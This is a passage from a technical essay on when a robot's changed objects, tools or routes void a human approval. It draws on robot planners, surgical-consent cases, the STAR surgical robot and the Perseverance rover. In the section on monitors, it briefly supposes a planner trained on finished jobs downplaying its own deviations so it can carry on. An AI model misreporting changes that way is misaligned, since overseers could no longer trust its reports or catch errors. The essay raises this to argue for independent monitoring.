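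Whether approval extends to a second plastic jug depends on what the approver had in mind. A description such as "any empty plastic jug on this table, up to 0.4 kg" is probably enough for jugs, but it is not enough for a resident's own cup or a beaker holding one person's tablets, where a physically identical object could be the wrong one. The record should therefore show whether the approval covers any object that fits a description or only a particular object.

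Like the scouring pad, the glass jug is a different kind of object, because it has very little in common with the plastic jug except the name.

### How a planner links "jug" to one particular jug

A plan contains the word "jug", but the robot's hand needs a location. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, describe one way of getting from one to the other when the user wants a particular object. The user supplies about five photographs of, say, their own cup. When they ask for "my cup", the software takes the word "cup" and runs a detector that draws a box round every cup in view. A neural network turns each photograph and each boxed image into a list of numbers. Each photograph then votes for the box it most resembles, and the box with the most votes wins:

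$$b^*=\arg\max_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[i=\arg\max_j\cos(e_j,z_k)\big]$$

Here *eⱼ* is the list for box *j*, *zₖ* is the list for photograph *k*, and cos measures how similar the two lists are. The software outlines the winning cup, tints it in the camera image, and changes the instruction to something like "the red cup". A tracker follows the outline from frame to frame.

According to Lee and colleagues, a standard policy without such help treats "my cup" as "a cup". Finding the object again in every frame doesn't solve this, because the software can switch from one cup to another partway through a movement.

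The vote picks the best match in view, however poor that match is. Suppose the kitchen robot has five photographs of the plastic jug. While both jugs are visible, the plastic one should win easily. If somebody then moves the plastic jug behind the kettle and the software searches again, the glass jug is the only candidate and gets all five votes, while the plan still reads "carry the jug to the sink". Requiring a minimum similarity score would help, as long as the robot stops when no object meets it. When Lee and colleagues' software finds no candidate or loses track of the object, it instead passes the ordinary camera image to the policy, which then chooses among lookalikes more or less at random.

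The link can also fail inside the learned policy that moves the arm. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set up six real scenes with several objects in reach and changed only the object named in the instruction. The policy π0.5 completed the task with the old object in 74.2% of trials and with the new one in 5.8%. For another policy, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. An earlier simulated test in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had the same result. The robot was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup.

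Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal numbers, and it accurately recovered which object the instruction named. The networks had therefore encoded the new word, but it rarely controlled which object the policies chose. One likely reason is that robot training data often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. Policies trained on more varied instructions may do better.

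To catch this failure, a monitor has to check which object the robot's hand is approaching. A monitor that reads the plan would miss it, and one that inspects the policy's internal state might miss it too.

Comparing the wording of plans can also raise false alarms. The system in *VLA²* (2025) replaces unfamiliar object names with synonyms that its policy already knows, so the text changes even though the object is the same. Such a change shouldn't void an approval. The full system averaged 76.2% success, against 26.2% for a version without its added modules, and replacing names contributed most on unfamiliar objects.

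### How planners choose a substitute

Sometimes a robot changes the object on purpose because the one it needs is missing, dirty or in use. A system called COWP, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, built on GPT-3, does this in three steps:

1. Before each action, the software asks the language model whether the action is suitable in the current situation, for instance filling a cup that is broken.
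2. If the answer is no and the ordinary planner can't find another way, the software goes through the other objects in the room. For each one it asks a question such as "Is it suitable for a robot to fill a bowl with water?"
3. If several objects pass, it asks which is the most suitable for the task.

In the demonstration on a real robot, a user wanted a cup to drink water from, but the cup had cutlery in it. The robot brought a bowl instead, put it on the table and then explained why.

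Later systems look for objects that can do a job they were not made for. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes RoboTool, which used a hammer as a hook to pull a milk carton within reach and a surfboard as a bridge between two sofas. In *GROW²* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026), a robot can cut a cake with the edge of a plate. A vision-language model lists the objects in view and their parts, then chooses a tool, a part to hold it by and a part to cut with.

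In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) rely less on the language model's judgement. Their robot starts with a tool it can already use, such as a toy hockey stick for pulling a puck. GPT-5.2 suggests features that might matter, and the software tests altered sticks in simulation, such as longer or heavier ones, to find which features affect success and what range of each one works. The robot then looks for an object within those ranges, such as a walking cane or a curtain hanger.

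| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COWP (Ding and colleagues) | 12 simulated dining tasks, with problems drawn from 1,085 that people had suggested | Completed 67.8% of tasks and handled 36.9% of the problems |
| RoboTool (Xu and colleagues) | Six tasks, ten runs each | 87% success in simulation, 77% on real robots |
| GROW² (Deng and colleagues) | Five kinds of task | 86.7% success in simulation, and about the same in 50 real trials |
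| Simulated tool variants (Akbulut and colleagues) | Finding the suitable tools for pulling, scooping and reaching a high shelf | 90%, 40% and 66.7%. GPT-5.2 alone found 20%, 0% and 0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems by their percentages, but the results suggest that choosing the object is still a weak point. Choosing the wrong tool or part was the largest cause of failure in GROW²'s real trials, and methods that judged tools from images tended to favour crowbars that were too heavy for the arm.

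None of these four systems asks the user before substituting. Ding and colleagues present this as an advantage, because depending on people would limit the robot's autonomy. Their tests took some account of what people would accept, though the six volunteers, all graduate students in engineering, judged the plans afterwards and on behalf of imaginary users. Drinking water from a pan, for example, counted as a failure even though it is possible.

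*Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) describes a system that gives people more say. A person can tell the robot to fetch a different tool, and a vision-language model picks one that fits the request. The model chose correctly in 9 of 10 simulated corrections, but the person still has to notice the wrong tool and speak up.

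With little extra software, COWP could ask the user before making the substitution. When it chooses the bowl, it already has most of the information the question would need: the original object, the substitute and the reason for the change.

All four systems mainly test whether a substitute will work. A toy shoe was one of the candidates for scooping sweets out of a bowl in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. The owner of the sweets might not want a shoe in the bowl, even if it scooped perfectly.

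### The greenhouse robot and the hose

*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an invented example of a tool that works but starts a fire. Someone asks a robot to water plants that sit under heat lamps. They expect it to use a watering pail and don't know that it can use a hose. The robot chooses the hose because that plan is the most efficient. Cold water hits the lamps, the glass shatters, and sparks set the greenhouse on fire.

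The robot has met its stated goal, since the plants are wet. Sikes and colleagues describe what went wrong as goal state divergence, the set of facts on which the expected and actual final states differ:

$$\mathrm{GSD}=s^{H}\,\Delta\,s^{R}$$

Here *sᴴ* is the final state the person expected and *sᴿ* is the one the robot produced. The symbol Δ denotes the facts that are true in only one of them, so it includes "a lamp is broken" but not "the plants are watered," which is true in both.

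Software can calculate this set of differing facts only if it has a model of what the person expects. When the person's exact plan is unknown, Sikes and colleagues calculate the largest and smallest possible number of differing facts. Like a count of changed steps, these numbers don't show which facts differ, so an approver would learn more from a list of the facts.

The person in the greenhouse would have objected to the hose but had no reason to think of it. That is a good reason for a record to list permitted tools, as the kitchen record does, rather than forbidden ones.

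Sikes and colleagues propose to prevent the problem by changing the surroundings: move the hose out of reach, put the pail nearby, or fit covers to the lamps. A care home could do the same by keeping scouring pads in a closed cupboard. The robot then doesn't need to ask the person, but this works only for hazards that somebody has foreseen.

### What a patient's consent covers

Courts have decided similar cases about surgeons. In the first, a woman in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in worse condition than the right, and operated on it instead. She sued, claiming the operation had badly damaged her hearing, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50. The trial judge found the sum excessive and ordered a new trial, and both sides appealed.

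In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that consent allows a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The surgeon had operated skilfully and, on the evidence, to the patient's general benefit, which could reduce the damages but could not replace her consent. When the case came back to the court, Lewis (1906) summarized the earlier ruling as holding that the surgeon had no authority to operate on the left ear without express or implied consent.

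Under an exception Brown allowed, a surgeon who finds an unexpected condition during an authorized operation may treat it if leaving it would endanger the patient's life or health. The court would not apply the exception here because the surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination, after deciding that the right ear didn't need the operation, and the evidence did not settle whether the left ear needed immediate surgery. A Florida court later quoted a similar emergency rule in *Chambers v. Nottebaum*.

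North Carolina's Supreme Court went further in *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956). The patient had agreed to have her appendix removed. During the operation, the surgeon found enlarged cysts on her left ovary, each slightly less than an inch across, and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis (inflammation of a vein) in her leg and sued, but the court ruled for the surgeon.

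Chief Justice Barnhill reasoned that a patient who agrees to a major internal operation normally gives a general consent. The surgeon may then extend the operation if:

- the problem is in the area of the original incision
- sound professional judgement requires the extension
- the patient can't consent at the time, and nobody with authority to consent is immediately available
- there is no proof that the patient meant the consent to be narrower

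The decision did not require an emergency, although the surgeon thought the cysts could become dangerous.

Both patients were unconscious, but the results differed at least partly because of where the surgeons operated. The cysts in *Kennedy* were inside the incision that the patient had agreed to, while the left ear in *Mohr* was a different organ. The surgeon in *Kennedy* also found the cysts while doing the agreed operation, whereas the one in *Mohr* replaced the agreed operation with another. The two courts also understood consent differently. Brown compared it to a contract for a particular operation, while Barnhill thought that patients put themselves in a surgeon's care without specifying each step.

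Barnhill's reasons for the broader rule mostly don't apply in a dining room. Surgeons could not make a full diagnosis before cutting, and could not consult the patient once they had begun. The kitchen robot can see both jugs before it touches either, and the staff member is awake and probably nearby. Barnhill also relied on the patient's confidence in a surgeon chosen for skill, and robots that choose their own tools have not earned that confidence. The stricter rule in *Mohr* therefore suits the robot better, so a new object needs new consent, however well the robot would handle it.

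The court in *Mohr* also considered who can agree to a change. The patient's family doctor was in the operating room at her request and did not object to the change. The surgeon argued that this amounted to consent, but the court found no evidence that the patient had authorized the doctor to agree to a different operation. Similarly, a resident who watches the robot pick up the tea and says nothing has not approved it.

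### Properties whose change should void the approval

If the record covers any object that fits a description, instead of one individual object, the monitor needs a list of the differences that matter. Approval of the steps that use the object should be void if any of the following properties passes its limit. The list in effect specifies what counts as a replacement in kind. The limits are suggestions for the kitchen job, and other jobs would need their own.

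| Property | The approval does not cover the new object if | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | It weighs more than 0.4 kg | Force on the arm's joints after a lift of 1 cm |
| Temperature | Its surface or contents are above 40 °C | Thermal camera, before contact |
| Contents | A container approved as empty has anything in it | Camera from above, then weight |
| Sharpness | It has an edge, point or abrasive surface that the approved object lacked | List of known items |
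| Fragility | It could shatter and the approved object could not | List of known items, or a label |
| Ownership | It belongs to someone else, or the robot can't tell whose it is | Name tag, or a list of shared items |
| Contact with people | It would touch someone's skin, mouth or food and the approved object would not, or would pass within 1.0 m of a resident | Planned use and route |
| Reversibility | Using it could cause damage or loss that staff could not undo | List of known items and surfaces |

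The 0.4 kg and 1.0 m limits come from the record's effect ceiling. The 40 °C limit is a little above body temperature, so it allows objects at room temperature but excludes fresh tea. A yes-or-no rule is clearer for the other properties, because staff have no useful number to approve for something like the difference in fragility between glass and plastic.

Some limits need a minimum as well as a maximum. A robot approved to deliver a full 1 kg jug of water should stop if the jug weighs 0.6 kg, because the missing water has probably spilled.

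If the robot can't measure a relevant property of an object, it should treat the approval as suspended until someone decides whether it still applies. This will happen most often with ownership, because two identical cups can belong to different residents. The care home can reduce how often the robot has to ask by tagging shared items once, which is easier than teaching it to guess ownership.

A robot should first run the checks that need no contact. Akbulut and colleagues' robot estimates a tool's mass from the torque on its joints after lifting it, and stops if the mass is outside the working range. That is a good way to detect hidden contents, but the robot has to lift the object first, even if it is a jug of hot tea. Cameras need no contact, but Deng and colleagues found ordinary depth readings unreliable for a transparent glass and a shiny bowl, and had to add another depth model to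 their system.

### Deviation 3: the glass jug of tea

The approval does not cover the glass jug. The monitor should block the grasp, and the robot should hold and ask.

The jug fails on almost every property in the list, and any one of these failures would be enough to void the approval. It weighs 1.4 kg, 3.5 times the limit, and it is hot, full and breakable. A spill could scald a resident. The jug may also belong to someone who is still drinking from it, and the next approved step, rinsing, would pour the tea away.

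If the plastic jug is still on the table, the staff member can point it out, and the robot can continue with the original job. The robot should not go back to the plastic jug without asking, because its software has just mistaken one object for the other and could make the same error at the next search. If the staff member wants the robot to carry the tea, they should approve that as a separate job, with its own limits on weight, liquid and distance from residents, and perhaps a lid.

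The ruling would be different for a second empty plastic jug of the same weight from the home's kitchen. But under the record as written, the robot would still have to ask, because the record covers only the jug "now standing" on the table. A staff member who doesn't mind which jug the robot washes should approve any jug that fits the description.

### Deviation 4: the scouring pad

The approval does not cover the scouring pad either. The robot should instead take a cloth from the drawer, which the record lists as an agreed alternative. If the drawer is empty, the robot should pause and ask.

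This case is less obvious because nobody is likely to get hurt. The pad is light, cool and cheap, probably belongs to the home, and would clean the table. But unlike the cloth, it is abrasive and could permanently scratch the polished surface. A pad from the sink could also leave grease or food on the table. As in the greenhouse, the robot would meet its goal but leave behind something the approver had not expected.

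Asking causes little disruption here, since the table can stay unwiped for a few minutes. If the robot had already started scrubbing, it would have to stop as soon as the monitor detected the problem, and the staff member would need to inspect the table and approve a tool for the rest of it.

The surface matters as much as the tool. Staff might be happy to list the scouring pad as an alternative for a steel worktop, and the robot could then use it there without asking. The entry should name the worktop as well as the pad, because "scouring pad allowed" alone would let the robot use the pad on the dining table too.

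## Altered paths and moved targets

In deviations 1 and 2, the kitchen robot keeps the approved steps, objects and tools and changes only its route. In the first, it swings 0.3 m wide to get round a chair. In the second, it goes round the other side of the table and passes 0.5 m behind a resident. Exact comparison doesn't work for movement, so the monitor needs a measure of how far two paths differ and a limit on that difference.

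### Why some movement has to be free

A controller lets the arm drift slightly and then corrects it, up to 1,000 times a second in Helix 02. Any approval has to allow these corrections.

People also approve routes without seeing everything on them. *A GNC Architecture for Planetary Rovers with Autonomous Navigation Capabilities* (2019) describes a 2018 field trial in which a test rover followed a roughly safe path that people had prepared in advance. Its software had to steer around hazards those people could not see, including dozens of cardboard rocks, so requiring the rover to stay on the exact path would have caused a collision. On the harder of two runs, the rover met more hazards while avoiding the first ones and had to move even further from the path.

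### Distance, corridor and side

The simplest test is the largest distance between the new path and the approved one. For each point *q* on the new path *Q*, the software finds the nearest point *p* on the approved path *P*. It then takes the largest of these distances:

$$d(Q,P)=\max_{q\in Q}\;\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert$$

The kitchen record allows a deviation of 0.5 m from the approved path. This test doesn't measure progress, since a robot that stops halfway or doubles back along the path has a deviation of zero. Detecting those changes requires checking the list of subgoals.

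A corridor test instead checks whether the new path stays inside an area that the approver accepted. The corridor can extend a fixed distance on either side of the approved route, or the approver can draw one that is wide in the middle of the room and narrow beside a chair where someone is sitting. The robot can choose its own path inside the corridor, but somebody has to draw the corridor first, or at least check one that software has drawn.

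Both tests should use the outline of the robot and its load, because a jug held out to one side can leave the corridor while the wheels stay in it.

The last test is whether the new path passes obstacles on the same side as the approved path. Suppose a string is pinned to a floor plan at the door and the sink, and passes to the left of the dining table between them. The string can slide into many shapes on the left, but it can't reach the right side unless someone lifts it over the table. Two paths with the same ends belong to the same homotopy class if one can slide into the other without crossing an obstacle.

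This can reveal a change that a distance check misses. Suppose the approved route passes a drip stand on the side away from a resident, and the new route passes between the stand and the resident, 0.4 m from the approved line. The change is within the 0.5 m tolerance, but the robot would catch the drip tube.

Used alone, the test is both too loose and too strict. A path can stay on the correct side of a resident and still brush their sleeve. But if the robot can pass each of ten chairs along a route on the left or right, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, and the approver won't care about most of the differences. The record should name the few obstacles whose side matters, such as the table and the people.

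The monitor should compare sides only for obstacles that were there when the person gave approval. If a chair later appears on the approved route, the route runs straight through it, so there is no approved side to compare against.

### When to show a person the new path

Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, used the side test to decide when a robot should consult a person. They simulated a robot crossing ground with obstacles and moving enemies. The user chose a route by mixing three aims, "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently", and the software kept calculating a new route in the background. Certain events, which they call triggers, made the software show the user the current and new routes, with one button to stay and another to switch.

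They proposed four triggers:

- **Time:** a set number of seconds has passed.
- **Change in intent:** the current path no longer matches the mix of aims the user chose.
- **Homotopy:** the new path passes obstacles on a different side.
- **User:** the person pauses the robot.

The intent trigger can fire even when the path has not changed. If an enemy moves next to a stealthy route, the route stays the same but is no longer stealthy. A resident who sits down beside the kitchen robot's approved route has a similar effect.

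To measure the match, the software represents the user's mix of aims as a list of weights *h*. A second list, *O*, holds the path's scores on the same aims. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h,O)=\frac{h\cdot O}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert O\rVert}$$

The trigger fires when the cosine between the user's weights and the path's scores falls below a threshold. Suppose a user gives two aims equal weight, *h* = (0.5, 0.5), and the path scores (0.6, 0.6). The cosine is 1. If the second score drops to 0.1, the cosine falls to 0.81, which may be enough to alert the user. But if both scores drop to 0.1, the path is worse on both aims and the trigger doesn't fire, because the cosine measures only the balance between them and is still 1. A robot near people therefore also needs a separate minimum for each aim, such as a minimum distance from residents.

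In 2019, Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, asked 50 people recruited online to judge three of the triggers. Each person looked at three still images per trigger, in which the robot had stopped to ask for advice. They rated how satisfied they were to be asked at that point and how likely they were to recommend the new path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely satisfied or likely) to 5 (the opposite). Averaging the scores for the separate images gives:

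| Trigger | Satisfied to be asked | Would recommend the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Change in intent | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| Homotopy | 1.86 | 1.77 |

People liked the time trigger significantly less than the other two triggers, which did not differ significantly from each other. But one time-trigger image scored 2.04 for satisfaction, where lower is better, and so did better than two of the three intent-trigger images. The other two time-trigger images scored above 3.3. People seem to have minded the interruption less when there was something to decide.

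This is modest evidence. With only three images per trigger, the scores depend heavily on which images the researchers picked. Participants were not supervising a moving robot and had no other work to do, and the survey measured whether they liked being asked, not whether the old approval still held. The evidence gives some support to asking when a path changes sides, but little to asking after a set amount of time.

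### The surgical robot with a 3 mm rule

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, has a re-approval rule for a target that moves. It joins two cut ends of bowel, an operation called anastomosis that takes about 20 stitches. The tissue is soft, so it can shift or change shape between one stitch and the next. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe the procedure:

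1. The operator starts the planning. The robot waits for a pause in the patient's breathing and makes a 3D image of the tissue.
2. The software proposes two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It discards unusable plans and makes new ones, for instance when it predicts that the tool would hit the tissue.
3. The operator chooses a plan and approves it.
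4. The robot places one stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, and tightens it.
5. The robot takes another image and compares the position of each fluorescent marker on the tissue with its position just after the approval.
6. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software advises the operator to start a new plan and approve it. Otherwise it reports that the old plan is still usable and suggests going on to the next stitch.

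If *xᵢ*⁽⁰⁾ is the position of marker *i* just after the approval and *xᵢ*⁽ᵏ⁾ its position after stitch *k*, the software recommends a new plan when

$$\max_i \lVert x_i^{(k)}-x_i^{(0)}\rVert > 3\ \text{mm}$$

The 3 mm limit is based on the size of the tool. A larger shift is over half the width of the jaw that holds the tissue, so the old plan would put stitches in the wrong place. A designer can more safely derive a limit from their own robot's tool than copy the 3 mm figure.

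The rule compares every image with the one taken just after approval, so small shifts can't add up unnoticed. It also uses the marker that has moved furthest, because an average could hide a large shift at one corner of the bowel.

Breathing does not count as a shift, although it moves the bowel many times a minute. The robot takes its images at the same point in each breathing cycle and times its stitches to the pause in breathing. The tissue is still for 1.143 seconds, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds. A care-home robot could ignore a door that swings open and shut, and react only if the door stays open across its route.

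The software advises the operator, who makes the decision. That is reasonable when someone watches the whole operation. Nobody watches the kitchen robot all the time, so its monitor would have to block the next step itself.

### What 83% and 57.8% measure

Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on artificial bowel. STAR joined five samples. Four surgeons each joined two, one by hand with keyhole instruments and one by steering a da Vinci surgical robot. A moving platform imitated breathing, and the researchers deformed each sample three times by loosening and tightening the threads that held it.

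STAR placed 118 stitches, 83% of them correctly on the first attempt. For the rest, the operator had to adjust the robot's position, by 3.1 mm on average. STAR needed 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, compared with 1.03 for surgeons working by hand and 0.44 for surgeons steering the da Vinci. It took 55 minutes per sample, about as long as surgeons took by hand but much longer than the 32 minutes they took with the da Vinci. Replanning and supervision, including approving plans, added nearly 20 minutes.

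The team then used STAR on four living pigs and compared them with one pig that a surgeon operated on by hand. Only 66% of STAR's 86 stitches were correct on the first attempt. For safety, the team had the operator approve more actions, including the firing of the needle, and reduced the number of replanning steps. Each operation still used three plans on average, which took 8.5 minutes in all.

In the group's earlier system for open surgery, 57.8% of stitches needed no adjustment. The newer robot's rise to 83% does not show how much the re-approval rule helped, because the two systems differed in many other ways. The earlier system did not allow for breathing, remove noise from its plans, predict collisions or detect tool failures. It offered one kind of plan, and the operator had to monitor every small step. The newer robot also worked through small openings, which makes stitching harder,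 and its 83% was measured on artificial tissue.

No group in the experiment used the new robot with the 3 mm rule switched off. The percentage also reflects the quality of the stitching more than the effect of approval. Twelve of the 20 corrections on artificial bowel were at corners, and the causes included small planning errors, tool positioning and shallow bites. The rule would not catch a badly aimed needle if the tissue had stayed still. STAR shows that re-approval can fit into a real procedure, though it added several minutes to each operation.

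### Moved targets in the kitchen

If someone slides the plastic jug 0.2 m along the table, the robot's path has to end in a new place. The side test can't strictly compare the two paths, because they no longer share both ends. The new path may also be far from the old one only because the arm has to reach further.

STAR's rule suggests that it is better to ask whether the approved action still works at the new position and stays within its limits. Once the robot has confirmed that the jug is still empty, it may reach for the jug at its new position if it can do so from the approved stopping place, with its whole arm inside the corridor and at least 1.0 m from residents. If the jug is now beside a resident's elbow, the limit on distance from people stops the robot, even if the jug has moved only 0.2 m.

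### A Mars rover inside its limits

Staff on Earth plan the drives of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, usually one to three Martian days at a time, and the rover chooses its own path between the waypoints they set. On long drives, these waypoints are up to about 120 m apart (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, 2023). Each waypoint has a tolerance, and staff can add keep-in zones the rover must not leave and keep-out zones it must not enter. Each pixel in the maps from orbit covers 30 to 60 cm of ground, so staff could not approve an exact path between small rocks. The rover's software looks up to 15 m ahead for hazards and weighs possible paths against the marked zones (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025).

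Staff also choose how much freedom the rover has on each drive. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, define four modes, and Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, give the distance driven in each up to December 2025:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Drives round hazards it detects and round keep-out zones | 31.9 km |
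| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth without checking the ground ahead for hazards | 9.9 km |
| Guarded | Checks the ground ahead, and stops if there is a hazard on the path | 0.3 km |
| Avoid keep-out zones | Drives round the marked zones only | 0 km |

Guarded mode comes closest to a rule that any needed change voids the approval. Staff have used it for less than 1% of the distance.

In the campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe, the rover covered just over 5 km in 24 drives over 31 Martian days. Twenty-two drives ran until the time allowed for driving ended, and a software fault cut one short. The other ended because the rover ran out of permitted paths. Staff had marked keep-out zones over two craters, leaving a narrow gap between them. The rover had driven about 470 m since its last instructions, and its position estimate had become so uncertain that no path through the gap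 was sure to miss both zones. It stopped after 14 m that day and waited. Staff had expected this might happen. The next day, under a new plan, it drove 245 m.

The rover stopped this rarely partly because of the route staff chose. They sent it 4.8 km round a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops instead of 2.4 km straight across, because it would have stopped too often on the shorter route. Care-home staff could likewise approve a longer route through the emptier half of the dining room.

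Staff sometimes change a limit when the rover keeps reaching it. In late 2024, the rover crossed ground so featureless that it could not track its movement by comparing camera images, and the failures ended two drives. For the next drive, staff switched off the usual stopping rule and required one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew that the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward, and that it was unlikely to get stuck on such firm ground. Staff loosened the limit for one stretch of ground and stated their reason, and the rover could not have loosened it itself.

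### Uncertain position uses up the margin

The stop between the craters shows why a limit on distance has to allow for measurement error. If a robot's estimate of its distance from a person could be wrong by up to *e*, and the true distance must be at least *c*, the measured distance must be at least *c* + *e*. With an error of up to 0.1 m, the kitchen robot has to measure at least 1.1 m to be sure it is at least 1.0 m away.

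On a long drive, Perseverance's estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 m. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to compare its own panoramas with maps from orbit and locate itself to within about 25 cm in roughly two minutes. It can then continue without waiting for staff to confirm its position, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The rover therefore has one less reason to ask staff, though none of its limits were relaxed.

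Designers can also count the same uncertainty twice. *KEPT* (2026) explains that a planner in a tunnel or mine may add its own clearance to a keep-out zone that already allows for sensor error. This can close a narrow passage that the zone itself leaves open. Suppose the kitchen robot is 0.5 m wide and has to pass between two seated residents. If it needs 1.0 m of clearance plus 0.1 m for error on each side, the gap must be at least 2.7 m wide. If its planner adds another 0.2 m on each side, the robot needs 3.1 m and won't enter a 3.0 m gap that it had permission to use.

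### Ten centimetres near a face

Suppose a robot arm carries a spoon past a resident's face at a distance of 15 cm. A 10 cm shift towards the face leaves 5 cm. Now suppose a robot 0.6 m wide drives down the middle of an empty hallway 2 m wide, with 0.7 m to spare on each side. The same shift leaves 0.6 m on one side. All three path tests could give the same answer in both cases, even though the first shift uses two-thirds of the space and the second uses a seventh.

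Rankin and colleagues note that Perseverance's software assesses only the shape of the ground, so staff have to mark sand traps, sample tubes and targets of scientific interest by hand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) adds that wheel slip and soft soil can make ground difficult even when its shape looks passable. Maimone and colleagues describe a hill that looked easy but was so loose that many drives ended early, even after staff had raised the limits on slip. In a dining room, the unmarked hazards include wet floors, trailing cables and people who startle easily.

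A single tolerance for the whole room will therefore be too tight in some places and too loose in others. The tolerance could instead shrink as the route approaches a person. At a point *p* on the approved route, let *c*(*p*) be the current distance to the nearest resident, *c*ₘᵢₙ the minimum allowed and *e* the measurement error. The permitted shift towards that resident is

$$\tau(p)=\min\big(\tau_0,\;c(p)-c_{\min}-e\big)$$

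where τ₀ is the ordinary tolerance. With the record's 0.5 m and 1.0 m, and an error of 0.1 m, this gives:

| Nearest resident to the approved route | Permitted shift towards them |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the room | 0.5 m |
| 1.6 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.3 m | 0.2 m |
| 1.0 m | None, and the approved route itself is too close |

In the last row, the formula gives −0.1 m. A negative result means someone has come too close to the approved route, so the robot should not follow that route even though it has proposed no change. The monitor has to keep recalculating the result because people move.

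The minimum distance should also depend on the people and the load. A staff member who can see the robot coming may be comfortable at 0.5 m, while a resident who is asleep, unsteady or facing away needs more. Hot liquid or a sharp tool justifies a larger distance than a cloth. A robot that feeds someone has to come much closer than 1.0 m, so its record would need a separate minimum for the spoon and a tolerance of a centimetre or two near the face. The care home should make these judgements in advance, since the planner would tend to favour the shorter route.

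### Deviation 1: the detour round the chair

The approval covers the detour. The robot should go round the chair without asking, and the monitor should log the change.

Suppose the approved route passes 1.6 m from the nearest resident, and the detour takes the robot 0.3 m towards that person, which is the worse direction. The robot would then pass at 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 m. Taking off 0.1 m for measurement error leaves 1.2 m, still above the 1.0 m limit. The detour also stays within the 0.5 m tolerance and on the same side of the table. The robot doesn't touch the chair, so the assumption that it can reach the sink without moving anything still holds.

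A small change in the room could reverse this ruling. If the resident were 1.3 m from the approved route, the same detour would leave a planned clearance of 1.0 m, but the actual clearance could be 0.9 m, so the monitor should block it. The robot could still pass the chair on its other side without asking, if there is room within the tolerance.

If a second chair forced the robot another 0.3 m in the same direction, it would be 0.6 m from the approved route and would have to hold and ask.

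### Deviation 2: the route behind the resident

The approval does not cover this route. The monitor should block it, and the robot should hold and ask.

Suppose the table is 0.9 m wide, and both routes run 0.6 m from its edge, on opposite sides. Halfway along a long table, the two routes are 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.1 m apart. The new route fails every test that the detour passed:

| Test | Limit | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
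|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the approved route | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 2.1 m |
| Inside the approved corridor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same side of the table | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance from the nearest resident, less 0.1 m for error | At least 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 0.4 m |

The distance from the resident would be enough to void the approval, because it breaks the effect ceiling. The robot would also be behind the resident, who could not see it coming. If the resident pushed their chair back 0.4 m to stand up, only 0.1 m would remain.

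The question may be unnecessary, depending on why the route changed. If the planner changed it because someone was standing on the approved route, the record already allows the robot to wait up to two minutes. If the planner merely found a shorter route, staff could add an entry that sends the robot back to the approved one whenever it is still open.

If nobody were on the far side of the table, the route would no longer exceed the ceiling. The robot would still have to ask under the present record, since 2.1 m is more than four times the tolerance. Staff who don't mind which way it goes could list "either side of the table, at least 1.0 m from every resident" as an agreed alternative. The monitor would then only have to check the distance to residents, not which side the robot takes.

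## Catching the change, holding the robot, and acting first in an emergency

In each kitchen case, the monitor has to detect the change before the robot acts on it, and the robot needs a safe way to wait for an answer. Occasionally the robot can't wait, because someone could get hurt in the meantime.

### Why the planner should not judge its own change

The planner has the details of what changed and why, but if it also decides whether the change matters, it will rely on the same information that led to the change. A planner that has mistaken the glass jug for the plastic one will also conclude that the object is the same. If its training rewarded finished jobs, it may also tend to classify changes as minor, because the robot can then carry on.

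*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate program between the planner and the robot to decide which actions go ahead. The planner can only request a skill, such as grasping, and supply the details. Each skill has a written description of the conditions it needs, its risk level and, if possible, how to reverse it. The program first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its current surroundings, then whether it may use it in the way requested. It can allow the request, refuse it, refer it to a person, or tighten its limits, for instance by lowering the speed near people. Tightening a limit seldom needs new approval, though a slower robot may miss a deadline.

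Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks, provided there is no other path to it. A maintenance app that can also move the arm would break the guarantee.

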